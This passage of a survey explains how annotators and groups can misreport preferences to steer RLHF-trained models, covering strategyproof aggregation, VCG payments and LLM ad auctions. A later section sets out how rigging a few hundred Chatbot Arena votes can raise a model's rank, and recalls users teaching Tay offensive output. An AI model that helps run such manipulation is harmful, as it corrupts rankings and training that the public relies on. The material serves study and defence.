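At least 48 of the 51 must take part, so nobody can change the winner alone. The plan is also risky for the 51, because if three of the 49 expect it and rank the refusal first, the refusal wins. The 51 like that result least, while the 49 still prefer it to the direct answer.

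Training makes the plan less attractive because it produces a lottery over responses instead of a single winner. The false reports leave the three fitted scores almost equal. With $\beta$ at 5, the trained model gives the direct answer 38% of the time, the refusal 33% and the hedged answer 29%, whereas with honest reports it gives the hedged answer 97% of the time. If the 51 value the direct answer at 1 and the refusal at 0, they gain from this lie only if they value the hedged answer at less than about 0.5.

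An and Du conclude that the developer has to choose incentives, a way of sampling people and questions, and a way of combining answers that all still work when participants try to manipulate the result.

### Exaggeration when each annotator has a separate fit

Pooled comparisons hide how strongly people feel, so some newer methods estimate each annotator's rewards separately and then combine the estimates. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this gives annotators a reason to exaggerate their preferences.

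In this setting, $k$ annotators each judge $n$ pairs of responses that the developer chose in advance. As in earlier models, annotator $i$ values a response at a weighted sum of its features, $\langle\theta_i,\phi\rangle$. Honest annotators choose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry model with their own weights $\theta_i$. Dishonest annotators answer every question as if they had different weights. All annotators care about the resulting policy.

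One existing method adds up the annotators' estimated rewards and chooses the response with the highest total. Suppose the features are detail and warmth, and the model must choose between a balanced response, with 0.5 of each, and a dry one, with 0.75 of detail and no warmth. The first annotator cares only about detail and the second only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. If both are honest, the balanced response totals 1 and the dry one 0.75, so the model gives the balanced one. Now suppose the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail. Their estimated reward for the balanced response drops to 0, which lowers its total to 0.5, so the model gives the dry one. The first annotator's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

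The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that protects the worst-off annotator. Suppose the second annotator now gives both features a weight of 0.5. The balanced response is worth 0.5 to each annotator, while the dry one is worth 0.75 to the first and 0.375 to the second. If both annotators are honest, the method picks the balanced response because its lowest utility is 0.5, compared with 0.375 for the dry one. If the first annotator again claims to hate warmth, the balanced response appears to be worth nothing to them, so the method switches to the dry one.

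A single liar can do much more damage than this. Suppose ten annotators care only about accuracy, with a weight of 0.1 each, and an eleventh cares only about warmth, with a weight of 1. One response scores 0.99 on accuracy and 0 on everything else. The other scores 0 on accuracy, 0.01 on warmth and 1 on emoji use, which nobody values. The total value to the group is 0.99 for the first response and 0.01 for the second. But if the eleventh annotator pretends to care only about emoji use, with a weight of 1, the second response appears to be worth 1 and wins. Lying gains the eleventh annotator only 0.01 but reduces the group's total value from 0.99 to 0.01.

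Kleine Buening and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that one annotator can destroy nearly all the welfare that the summing method would otherwise achieve. The construction depends on the other annotators having mild preferences. The liar claims the largest weight allowed, 1, while each of the ten honest annotators has a weight of 0.1. If the honest annotators also had weights of 1, the accurate response would be worth 9.9 and the lie would fail.

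### What full protection costs

Could a better method remove every incentive to lie and still serve people well? In the worst case it could not. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a strategyproof method with $k$ annotators can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare, even with unlimited data. The proof turns a training method into a voting rule:

1. Give each response a feature of its own, so that annotators can rank the responses in any order. Let each annotator value their favourite at 1, their second choice at just under 1 and everything else at almost nothing.
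2. Applied to such annotators, a strategyproof training method is a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a rule that does not use chance must then either always pick one fixed annotator's favourite or never pick more than two of the responses.
3. If one annotator dictates, suppose all the others rank the dictator's favourite last and the dictator's second choice first. The method picks a response worth about 1 in total, when another is worth almost $k$.
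4. If the method can pick only two responses, suppose everyone ranks two different ones at the top. The method's choice is then worth almost nothing to anybody.

Such a method has a distortion (defined in the last section) of at least $k$. With 100 annotators, it can guarantee at most 1% of the best achievable welfare.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard's theorem on voting rules with lotteries to extend the bound to randomised methods, so randomising does not improve the guarantee. One example is random dictatorship, which picks an annotator at random and chooses their favourite response. Suppose each of 100 annotators has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and all of them value the same compromise at 0.99. The compromise would bring a total of 99, but random dictatorship never selects it and brings a total of 1. If nobody's utility is negative, random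 dictatorship achieves at least $1/k$ of the best possible total on average, because each of the $k$ annotators gets their favourite with probability $1/k$ and no response can be worth more in total than everyone's favourites put together.

The bound applies to the worst case and assumes that annotators could rank at least three responses in any order of preference. A designer who knows more about people's preferences, or about what the model can do, may be able to avoid it.

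### Taking the median

Suppose five people say how detailed a model's answers should be, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own number. Their true preferences are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. If they report these, the mean is 4 and the median is 3. If the person at 10 reports 20 instead, the mean rises to 6, which is closer to 10, but the median stays at 3. That person can move the median only by reporting a number below 3, which moves it further from 10. A report of 0, for example, would lower it to 2.

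Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this idea to annotators' weights. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. Fit each annotator's weights separately, choosing the ones that make that annotator's answers most probable. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, or MLE.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights behind the answers.
3. For every combination of weights from these regions, take the median weight of each feature across annotators.
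4. Score each policy by the lowest value it has under any of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The last step is the pessimistic one. It keeps the method from choosing a policy that looks good only because of an estimation error.

The method relies on the strong assumption that the model can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. For instance, it must be able to become more detailed without becoming less warm. The best policy then sets a feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, the method would amount to a majority vote on each feature. An annotator who wants more detail could not gain by exaggerating, and claiming to want less would only help the annotators who do want less.

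The assumption matters, as an example with three annotators shows. Suppose the model can give either a detailed answer or a warm one, but not both. The first annotator gives detail a weight of 3 and warmth a weight of 2, the second gives them 2 and 4, and the third gives them 5 and 6. The median weights are 3 for detail and 4 for warmth, so the warm answer wins, which two of the three prefer. But if the first annotator, who prefers detail, claims a weight of 10 for it, the median for detail rises to 5 and the detailed answer wins. Real features often conflict in this way. A more detailed answer is usually longer, and a franker one may be less polite.

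Two bounds describe the method when the developer has to estimate the weights. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the most that annotator $i$ can gain by lying is

$$C\,c_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

and the welfare lost compared with the best policy is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} + C\,k\,c^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features and $C$ stands for constants that may differ between terms. The factor $c_i$ is large if annotator $i$'s comparisons reveal little about some policy the model could adopt, and $c^*$ is large if some annotator's comparisons reveal little about the best policy. The bound on lying requires data about every possible policy because a lie could lead the method to choose any of them.

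Estimation error leaves some incentive to lie. If an annotator only slightly prefers more detail, the fit may get the sign of that preference wrong, so the annotator can gain by exaggerating it. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the welfare bound still holds if annotators use any strategy that is best for them whatever the others do, because such a strategy never reverses a sign and exaggeration only makes the sign easier to detect.

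Both bounds shrink slowly. Quadrupling the comparisons per annotator halves the possible gain from lying. Adding annotators reduces the first part of the welfare loss but increases the second. To keep the second part about the same, a developer who doubles the number of annotators needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total. With 4,096 features and 100 comparisons per annotator, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 6.4. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 409,600 comparisons from each person.

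Another problem with the first part of the welfare bound is that its proof treats the median weight as close to the mean weight when there are many annotators. This is true if weights are spread symmetrically around their mean, but not in general. Suppose 70% of annotators give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 30% give it −0.5. The mean is −0.08, so the group is better off with less of the feature. But the median is 0.1 however many annotators the developer recruits, so the method provides as much of the feature as it can. The median is unaffected by how strongly the 30% object, whether they are exaggerating or sincere.

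### Voting on one query at a time

Wojtowicz and colleagues set aside the problem of estimating preferences. They suppose that people report their weights directly and ask which rules for combining them are strategyproof. In their model, each query $z$ is a choice between two responses whose features differ by $\alpha_z$. If the deployed model picks the first response with probability $p_z$, its effect on everyone can be summarised by one list of numbers, the impact vector:

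$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\left(p_z-\tfrac12\right)\alpha_z\right]$$

A person with weights $\theta$ then gains exactly $\langle\theta,\psi\rangle$ compared with a coin toss. Suppose the two responses differ by one unit of detail in half the queries and by one unit of warmth in the other half. A model that picks the more detailed response 90% of the time and the warmer one 30% of the time has an impact of $\psi = (0.2, -0.1)$. Someone who values both features at 1 gains 0.1, and someone who values only warmth, also at 1, loses 0.1.

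Welfare is a linear function of the impact, and the possible impacts form a convex set, so results from welfare economics about such sets apply to alignment. One such result is that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it works like a menu. The other participants' reports determine which impacts are on a person's menu, and the rule selects the one this person likes best. The Vickrey auction has the same structure, since the other bids set the price and the bidder gets whichever they prefer, the item at that price or nothing. Nobody knows a full explicit list of strategyproof rules, but Wojtowicz and colleagues identify a useful family.

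In this family of rules, people vote separately on each query. A person's weights determine which of the two responses they vote for, and the model's probability of giving a response never falls when that response gains a vote. If everyone votes for the same response, the model always gives it. Each vote affects only one query and a person's utilities add up across queries, so each person does best by voting honestly on every query. Exaggerating a preference has no effect, because the rule doesn't use how strongly people feel.

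Majority rule on each query belongs to this family. So does random dictatorship, because drawing a person at random for each query gives each response a probability equal to its share of the vote. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match the lottery's average impact, either exactly or as closely as one likes, and so give each person the same expected welfare as the lottery would. The developer therefore doesn't have to train a model for each person and switch between them.

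Random dictatorship can still serve the group badly. Suppose 99 people prefer one response by 0.01 each, and one person prefers the other by 2. The second response is better in total, by 2 to 0.99, so always giving it would improve on a coin toss by about 0.5. Random dictatorship gives the first response 99% of the time, which is about 0.5 worse than a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, when welfare is measured relative to a coin toss, random dictatorship guarantees no positive share of what is achievable. This is consistent with the $1/k$ guarantee, which measures welfare from zero and requires that no utility is negative. In this example, random dictatorship achieves half of the best total if each response is worth nothing to the people who vote against it.

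### When ordinary RLHF is strategyproof

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF, which fits one model to everyone's pooled labels, has the same average impact as a lottery that answers each query by copying the label of a randomly drawn annotator. They assume that users' queries have the same distribution as the training queries, and that the deployed model chooses between two responses with the probabilities implied by the fit.

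If honest annotators always choose the response they prefer, the lottery is a proportional vote on each query, which makes pooled RLHF strategyproof. If each annotator also has the same chance of labelling every query, the lottery is a random dictatorship.

If honest annotators sometimes choose the response they like less, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, then how often they choose a response depends on how strongly they prefer it, and they can gain by acting more certain than they are. Suppose again that the 51 annotators value the direct answer at 1 and the hedged one at 0.9, that the other 49 value them at 0 and 1, and that $\eta$, the sharpness of people's choices, is 10. If everyone is honest, the direct answer gets 37% of the labels. If the 51 always choose it, it gets 51%. Each of the 51 then gains about 0.014, and each of the 49 loses about 0.14. The model has no best lie, because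 an annotator can always gain a little more by feigning slightly more certainty.

In the previous section, Gölz and colleagues could bound the welfare loss only because people make fewer mistakes when they care more about a choice. But this also gives people a reason to fake certainty, since it makes their preferences look stronger. If everyone does so, the feedback no longer shows how much people care, and training can only count how many people prefer each response.

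The result for noiseless labels is consistent with the example of the bloc that beat the Borda count, even though the bloc's labels had no noise either. The model in that example chose among three responses at once, so a false report about the hedged answer and the refusal improved the direct answer's chances. If the model only ever chooses between two responses, the same lie leads to more refusals in place of hedged answers and gains the 51 nothing. A real language model is closer to the three-response case, since it can write any response.

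### What honesty costs with real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how much would be lost under random dictatorship in four collections of real choices. For language-model responses, they used 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment data set, each with at least 20 comparisons, and described the responses by 15 features. The other three collections concern kidney allocation, the distribution of donated food by 412 Food Rescue, and the Moral Machine's dilemmas.

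| Data | Average majority margin | Welfare lost under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Language-model responses | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The majority margin is the gap between the shares of people who favour each option, so a margin of 0.60 corresponds to a split of 80 to 20. The loss is how far random dictatorship falls short of the best possible improvement over a coin toss, as a share of that improvement. It is smaller where people agree more, and far from the theoretical worst case.

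These figures measure how much welfare is lost by using a strategyproof rule when everyone is honest. To judge whether that loss is worth accepting, we would also need to know how much welfare lies would destroy under another rule. The estimates of individual preferences are also rough in places. In a sample of 200 Moral Machine participants, the fitted weights predicted only 60% of the choices that the researchers had held back, so some of the apparent disagreement may be noise. For the language-model responses, the weights predicted 74.5%.

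Average welfare also doesn't show whether some people lose out. Some of the 2,387 annotators did worse than under a coin toss, whether the model maximised average welfare, used pooled RLHF or followed random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore propose harm floors. The developer sets a minimum welfare for each person, such as the level a coin toss would give, and maximises average welfare while meeting these floors. This is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below their floor. In the data, the floors removed the worst outcomes but reduced average welfare, mostly because a small number of people had preferences that were hard to accommodate without lowering others' welfare.

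Harm floors do not guarantee honest feedback. A person who seems likely to fall below their floor gets more weight, so people have a reason to overstate how much a response would hurt them. Protecting the worst-off person is a special case of a harm floor, and in the example against MaxMin-RLHF, an annotator exploits that protection.

### Why the two sets of results are compatible

Kleine Buening and colleagues find RLHF open to manipulation, while Wojtowicz and colleagues find a version of it strategyproof. These findings are compatible because the two groups study different methods, and their annotators can misreport different things.

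| Method | What the reports convey | Can lying pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum or minimum of separately fitted rewards | Direction and strength of preference | Yes |
| Median of separately fitted weights | Direction and strength of preference | Only slightly, if the model can set each feature independently |
| Pooled RLHF, honest labels noisy | How often a person chooses each response | Yes |
| Pooled RLHF, honest labels noiseless | Which response a person prefers | No, if each query has two possible responses |
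| Random dictatorship | A person's preferred choices | No |

The positive results also rely on narrower sets of preferences than the $1/k$ bound, which allows any ranking of three or more responses. The median method avoids the bound by assuming that features can vary independently, and query-by-query voting avoids it by assuming that each decision is between two responses and that utilities add up across decisions. In both cases, a person's report on one issue cannot affect the outcome on another. The remaining loss comes from ignoring how strongly people feel, and in the worst case it is large under both methods.

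### Do real annotators lie?

There is little direct evidence that paid annotators misreport their preferences to steer a model, though Siththaranjan and colleagues show that they can have a reason to. A typical annotator contributes a tiny share of the data, may never use the finished model and doesn't know how the developer combines labels.

People do adapt their behaviour to algorithms that learn from them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, gave 750 people a music player and told them different things about how it learned their tastes. Those who heard that it mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" clicked these buttons 1.9 times as often as those who heard that it mainly used listening time. Participants who expected personal recommendations at the end also behaved differently from those who did not. In a later survey, nearly half said that they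 adapt their behaviour on real platforms, and some said that they ignore content they enjoy to avoid seeing too much of it. However, these users were shaping their own recommendations and mostly wanted the algorithm to learn their tastes correctly. An annotator who shapes a shared model has less to gain, and may want to mislead the developer.

Experiments on the ultimatum game come closer to training a shared model. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, neither player gets anything. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people responded to proposals for splitting $10. About half of them learned that their answers would train an AI system that they would meet in a later session. This group rejected unfair offers ($3 or less) more often than the others did,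 and fair offers just as often. A second experiment found the same effect when only other people would meet the AI system.

The participants received only 5% of their earnings from one of 24 rounds, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them less than a cent on average. Their motives are also uncertain. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people changed their behaviour to instil routines in AI. According to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from WashU, the researchers' university, the change persisted after training ended, and the researchers did not ask participants about their strategies. Kool suggested that people may have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without thinking about the consequences. Rejecting unfair offers may even be honest feedback about how people want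 an AI system to behave.

Organised groups are a more obvious danger than individual annotators. Treiman and colleagues recall Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users deliberately taught it to produce racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and it went offline within 16 hours. They sabotaged it through an open channel and did not try to exploit a voting rule.

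Outsiders can also manipulate public leaderboards that rank models by users' votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* shows in an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena that roughly a thousand votes could change the ranking if the site had no defences against bots. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* describes a more efficient attack. Any particular model appears in only about 1% of new contests, but the ratings depend on one another, so an attacker can also raise the model's rating by rigging votes between two others. In tests with about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank. The attack resembles the bloc's lie about the hedged answer and the refusal, since in both cases false reports about other options help the favourite. Both studies show that manipulation is feasible,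 but they don't show that anybody has done it.

False feedback that isn't strategic is much better documented. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer questions about values without having a settled opinion, or form one on the spot based on how the question is asked. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency was systematic, so collecting more labels of the same kind would not average it out.

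*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences. Reward models trained on such unstable labels showed no visible change on standard quality measures. Even people who answer carefully are not perfectly consistent. In the kidney data that Wojtowicz and colleagues used, participants changed their answers to 6.9% of repeated questions.

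Unstable answers weaken both approaches to strategyproofness. They violate the noiseless-label condition under which pooled RLHF is strategyproof, and they make it harder to estimate each annotator's weights for the median method. A strategyproof rule also protects only against people who know what they want and misstate it, so it can't correct the answers of someone who has no stable preference.

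## Can payments make people report their preferences honestly?

Without money, strategyproof training protects against exaggeration mostly by ignoring how strongly people feel, and Kleine Buening and colleagues showed how much this can reduce welfare. If people instead pay for the influence their reports have, a designer can give strong preferences more weight, because overstating them becomes expensive.

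### How a VCG payment works

Suppose two groups must share one of three versions of a model, and each group values each version at some amount of money.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 15 | 5 |

The VCG mechanism picks B, which has the highest total, and charges each group for the loss its presence imposes on the other. Without group 1, group 2 would still get B, so group 1 pays nothing. Without group 2, group 1 would get A, worth 10 to it, instead of B, worth 6, so group 2 pays 4. After payments, group 1 is 6 better off and group 2 is 5 better off.

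If group 1 claims that A is worth 16 to it, A wins by 16 to 15 and group 2 loses the 9 it would have had from B. Group 1 therefore pays 9 for an outcome actually worth 10 to it, and nets 1 instead of 6. Without payments, the lie would have raised its gain from 6 to 10.

The argument for honesty works for any number of participants. Let $v_j(x)$ be the value that participant $j$ reports for outcome $x$, and let $x^*$ be the outcome with the highest reported total. Participant $i$ pays

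$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x) - \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x^*)$$

If $u_i$ is the participant's true value, their net gain is

$$u_i(x^*) - p_i = \Big[u_i(x^*) + \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x^*)\Big] - \max_x \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x)$$

Participant $i$'s report cannot change the last term. The bracket is the total value of the outcome, calculated from $i$'s true values and everyone else's reports. Participant $i$ wants this total to be as large as possible, and an honest report makes the mechanism choose the outcome that maximises it. In a single-item auction, the formula gives the Vickrey rule, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, because that is the reported value the second-highest bidder loses when the winner takes part.

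Between 1961 and 1973, William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the idea of using payments to encourage people to report their preferences honestly. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies it to a system that allocates resources and learns from preference feedback.

The proof covers only a participant who lies alone. Suppose group 1 has two halves that each value A at 5, B at 3 and C at 0. If only one half claims to value A at 20, it gets A but pays 7, which is more than A is worth to it. If both claim 20, A would win even if either half were absent, so neither pays anything and both get their favourite. A single client could do the same by signing up under two names. VCG therefore does not protect against organised groups, which seem the most likely to manipulate a shared model.

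Another objection is that VCG measures preferences by how much people would pay. Suppose the members of group 1 become rich and would pay three times as much for the same benefits. Their values are now 30, 18 and 0, and A wins by 30 to 27, although neither group likes any version more or less than before. Adding up utilities always requires a common unit, as we saw with Harsanyi's theorem. VCG uses money, which is usually worth more to people who have less of it, so the wishes of the rich get more weight. The payments make people report their willingness to pay honestly, but they don't correct this bias.

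### Charging groups that share a fine-tuned model

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, applied VCG to a company that fine-tunes one language model for several groups. Each group submits a reward model and its number of members, $w_i$. Rewards are never negative, and each group's rewards are on a common scale, for example with a maximum of 1. The value $v_i(\pi)$ of a policy to a member of group $i$ is the average reward of its responses. Training then maximises

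$$S(\pi) = \sum_i w_i v_i(\pi) - D(\pi)$$

where $D$ is a drift penalty, such as the KL term in ordinary RLHF.

This objective gives groups a reason to polarise their reports. A group can't report a value above 1 for its favourite response, but it can report a value of zero for its least favourite. Training then moves probability away from that response and towards the ones the group prefers. Sun and colleagues prove that this misreport benefits the group whatever the other groups report, as long as the group values some responses more than others and gives even the worst one a positive value. If the worst response already has a value of zero, the group can usually gain by misreporting the value of other responses.

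The ordinary VCG payment does not fit because the drift penalty is not part of any group's value. Sun and colleagues keep the penalty in the calculation, in effect treating it as the cost to an extra participant who always tells the truth. Let $S_{-i}$ be the objective without group $i$'s value but with the penalty, and let $\pi^*$ be the trained policy. Group $i$ pays

$$p_i = \max_\pi S_{-i}(\pi) - S_{-i}(\pi^*)$$

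For example, suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, which are equally likely at the start. Group 1 values A at 1 and B at 0.5, and group 2 values A at 0.5 and B at 1. Each group has one member, and $\beta$ is 5, so the penalty is one fifth of the KL divergence.

| Group 1 reports | Chance of A | Value to group 1 | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 (honest) | 50% | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
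| 1 and 0 (polarised) | 92% | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

The lie gets group 1 a better model but raises its payment by more than the improvement is worth. For the same reason, it is unprofitable for a group to exaggerate its size. Groups also pay for the drift they cause, so even a group with no rivals would pay something.

This payment is essentially the only one that works. If the groups' sizes are public, any other payment that makes honesty a dominant strategy for the same training rule differs from it only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. If sizes are private, Sun and colleagues prove the same for training rules whose output changes gradually with the reports, which include welfare maximisation with a KL penalty. Their proof links the payments for different sizes by considering a group that likes all responses equally, since such a group has no effect on training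 however large it claims to be.

The provider therefore has little freedom to set prices. It could add a fixed fee to cover the cost of training, but any fee that doesn't depend on what the groups report will sometimes exceed what a group gains, and that group would do better not to take part.

The method also requires an objective that adds up the groups' values, so it doesn't cover Nash welfare or MaxMin-RLHF, which optimizes only for the worst-off annotator. If measurement error makes the rewards used in training differ from the reported ones by at most $\varepsilon$, a group of $w_i$ members can gain at most $2w_i\varepsilon$ by lying about its rewards.

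Computation is a bigger obstacle. A provider with ten groups must train ten extra models to find what would have happened without each group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can limit its search to the versions it saved during the main training run. This requires no extra training, but it no longer strictly guarantees honesty because those versions depend on the group's report. Or the provider can train the extra models for a shorter time, which keeps honest reporting optimal for each group but may require the provider to pay some groups.

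Sun and colleagues tested the payments with Llama-2 7B, a small open model. In one task, one group cared about harmlessness and the other about humour. In another, one group cared about the quality of summaries and the other about their faithfulness. To avoid training many models, the researchers trained one for each group's reward and mixed the models' weights to get a finite list of candidates. A group could lie by inflating its size or by shifting its reported rewards away from the other group's. Both lies benefited the group that told them when there were no payments, but with payments, honesty did best in every setting.

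The second result was expected, because the theorem guarantees it when the provider picks the best candidate from a fixed list. The first is more informative because it shows that a group can benefit from simple lies with a real language model. But the "groups" were reward models, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to the charges.

Sun and colleagues have in mind clients such as departments of a company or hospitals with different specialisations. These clients have budgets, can estimate what a better model is worth to them, and can decline the service. Charges are harder to defend for members of the public who must live with a general-purpose chatbot. VCG charges people when their preferences change the outcome for others. If a religious minority persuaded a developer to stop a model from mocking its faith, the minority would owe money for the loss to people who wanted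 those jokes.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) suggests that public agencies could impose such costs through taxes, and that AI companies could use personalised payments. Taxing people according to the opinions they express about a public matter would be close to charging them to vote, which most societies reject.

### An auction for each word

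Advertisers already pay for influence, so the objection about citizens is weaker for them. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) considers several advertisers who want to appear in the same space on a web page, each with a language model that writes its ads. The highest bidder could take the whole space, but an airline and a hotel in Hawaii might both prefer a joint ad.

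Language models write one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In the token auction, each advertiser submits a bid, and the platform averages the advertisers' probabilities, weighted by their bids:

$$q(t) = \frac{\sum_i b_i\, p_i(t)}{\sum_i b_i}$$

*Mechanism design for large language models* (Duetting and Zuo, 2025) gives an example in which three bidders' models choose the next word after "Mechanism Design for". The first bidder's model gives "Large" a probability of 80% and "Generative" 20%. The second always chooses "Large" and the third always chooses "Generative". Weighted by bids of 1, 2 and 2, the combined probability of "Large" is $(0.8 + 2)/5$, or 56%. The platform draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

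It is hard to put a value on what a given set of token probabilities is worth to an advertiser. Dütting and colleagues assume only that an advertiser prefers one set to another if, for every token, the first set's probability is closer to the advertiser's target and on the same side of it as the second's. Suppose an advertiser wants two tokens to have probabilities of 60% and 40%. It prefers a 70/30 split to 80/20, but the assumption doesn't determine whether it prefers 50/50 to 80/20, because those splits are on opposite sides of the target.

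They then require two properties. First, an advertiser should pay more exactly when it gets a result it prefers. Second, if one bid gets the advertiser a better result than another bid does against some rival bids, it should never get a worse result against other rival bids. They prove that any auction with both properties is equivalent to one with a monotone combining rule, under which a higher bid never gives the advertiser a worse result.

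The weighted average is monotone, but averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, which is also common in machine learning, is not. Suppose two bidders both want a certain token half the time. The first wants two other tokens 40% and 10% of the time, and the second wants them 10% and 40% of the time. If only one of them bids, the shared token appears half the time. If they bid equally, the logarithmic rule raises its probability to 56%, which is further from what both want.

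A monotone rule allows a version of second-price payments. In the example, the platform can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and write "Large" if the number is below the combined probability. The first bidder's bid raises that probability from 0.50 to 0.56, so it changes the token only if the number falls between those values. In that case, the bidder pays the smallest bid that would still have produced "Large"; otherwise, it pays nothing. The payment averages about 0.46 in the 6% of cases where the bid changes the token, so the expected payment is about 0.028.

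More generally, let $Q(b)$ be the total probability of the tokens that the bidder wants to appear more often, when it bids $b$. Its expected payment is

$$z(b) = \int_0^b \left[Q(b) - Q(t)\right]dt$$

A bidder that raises its bid $b$ slightly pays $b$ for each extra unit of probability. If it values a unit at $v$, it should keep raising the bid until $b$ equals $v$, so an honest bid is best.

This protects against false bids, but a bidder can still gain by submitting a false model, as with the polarised report. Suppose that, in a single step of text generation, the first bidder values each unit of probability at 1 until "Large" reaches its target of 80%. If it submits its true model, it gains 0.060 and pays 0.028, for a net gain of 0.032. If it submits a model that always chooses "Large", the combined probability rises to 60%, and it gains 0.100 and pays 0.046, for a net gain of 0.054.

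Dütting and colleagues assume that advertisers submit honest models. They argue that it would be implausible, or at least impractical, for an advertiser to steer a whole text by distorting the probabilities of single tokens. This was reasonable for the models of 2023, but it depends on what bidders can do, and an advertiser with a capable model could search for profitable distortions.

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models (Extended Abstract)*, by Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, describes a demonstration in which two copies of Google's Bard model with different prompts represented a fictional airline and a fictional resort. As the airline's share of the bids fell, the text changed from an ad for the airline to a joint ad and then to an ad for the resort. The prompts contained no prices or discounts, but several ads did, including a week at the resort for $1000 and a fourth night free.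 The auction balances the advertisers' wishes but doesn't account for the interests of readers, who might believe these offers.

### Advertising inside a chatbot's answer

The reader's interests matter even more when the ad is part of an answer to their question. Someone who asks which painkiller is safe to take with a certain medicine needs a correct answer, but an advertiser may gain from a wrong one. An auction that maximises the total value to advertisers can therefore make users worse off even when it works as intended.

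Newer mechanisms try to account for the user's interests, usually by penalising answers that differ from what the model would have written without ads. Soumalias and colleagues (2024) work with whole answers instead of tokens. Their mechanism samples several candidates from a reference model and gives advertisers an incentive to report truthfully how much they value each one. Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, credit this mechanism with limiting the distortion of answers, but object that it needs more computation as the number of advertisers grows.

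Han and Dai's own mechanism builds an answer in segments. For each segment, the model draws on one source, which is either an ad or ordinary content such as a Wikipedia page. The platform gives each ad a relevance score $q_i$ and sets a minimum bid:

$$r_i = \frac{\hat f(q_0)}{q_i}$$

Here $\hat f(q_0)$ is the value the platform assigns to the ordinary content, and it rises with that content's relevance $q_0$. If this value is 0.8, an ad with relevance 0.2 needs a bid of at least 4, and an ad with relevance 0.05 needs at least 16. Among the sources that remain, a higher bid or greater relevance raises the chance of selection. The payments make truthful bidding a dominant strategy if click rates are proportional to relevance.

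The minimum bid resembles a VCG charge for the harm an ad does to the user. However, the platform decides the size of that harm, and a rich advertiser can still buy a place for an irrelevant ad. In Han and Dai's experiments, answers stayed closer in meaning to ad-free answers than they did under an earlier mechanism. Similarity is an imperfect measure of what users want, since changing the name of one medicine barely alters an answer's wording but may matter a great deal.

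*LLM-Auction* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba, trains the language model itself to act as the auction. The model receives the user's question, the ads and the bids, and writes an answer in one pass. Training rewards answers that should earn clicks for high bidders, and penalises badly placed ads and drift from the original model. Calculating the exact payments that would make bidding truthful would require a sum over all possible answers, so advertisers pay their bid for each expected click.

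When advertisers pay what they bid, most have a reason to bid less than a click is worth to them. But some advertisers want as much value as possible while earning a fixed return on their spending. If a click is worth 2 to an advertiser that wants 2 back for every 1 it spends, it can pay up to 1 per click. A higher bid would miss the target and a lower one would win fewer clicks, so its best bid is 1. Zhao and colleagues prove that the ideal version of their auction is truthful in this sense for such advertisers, but not for those that maximise profit.

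*Token-Level Advertising* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returns to auctions for single tokens. Its mechanism gradually picks one winning advertiser. At each step, the advertisers report how much they value the possible continuations of the text. The platform draws the next token from a mixture of models, each suited to a different advertiser, then gives more weight to the advertisers whose models made that token likely. The final weights are the advertisers' shares of the sponsored outcome.

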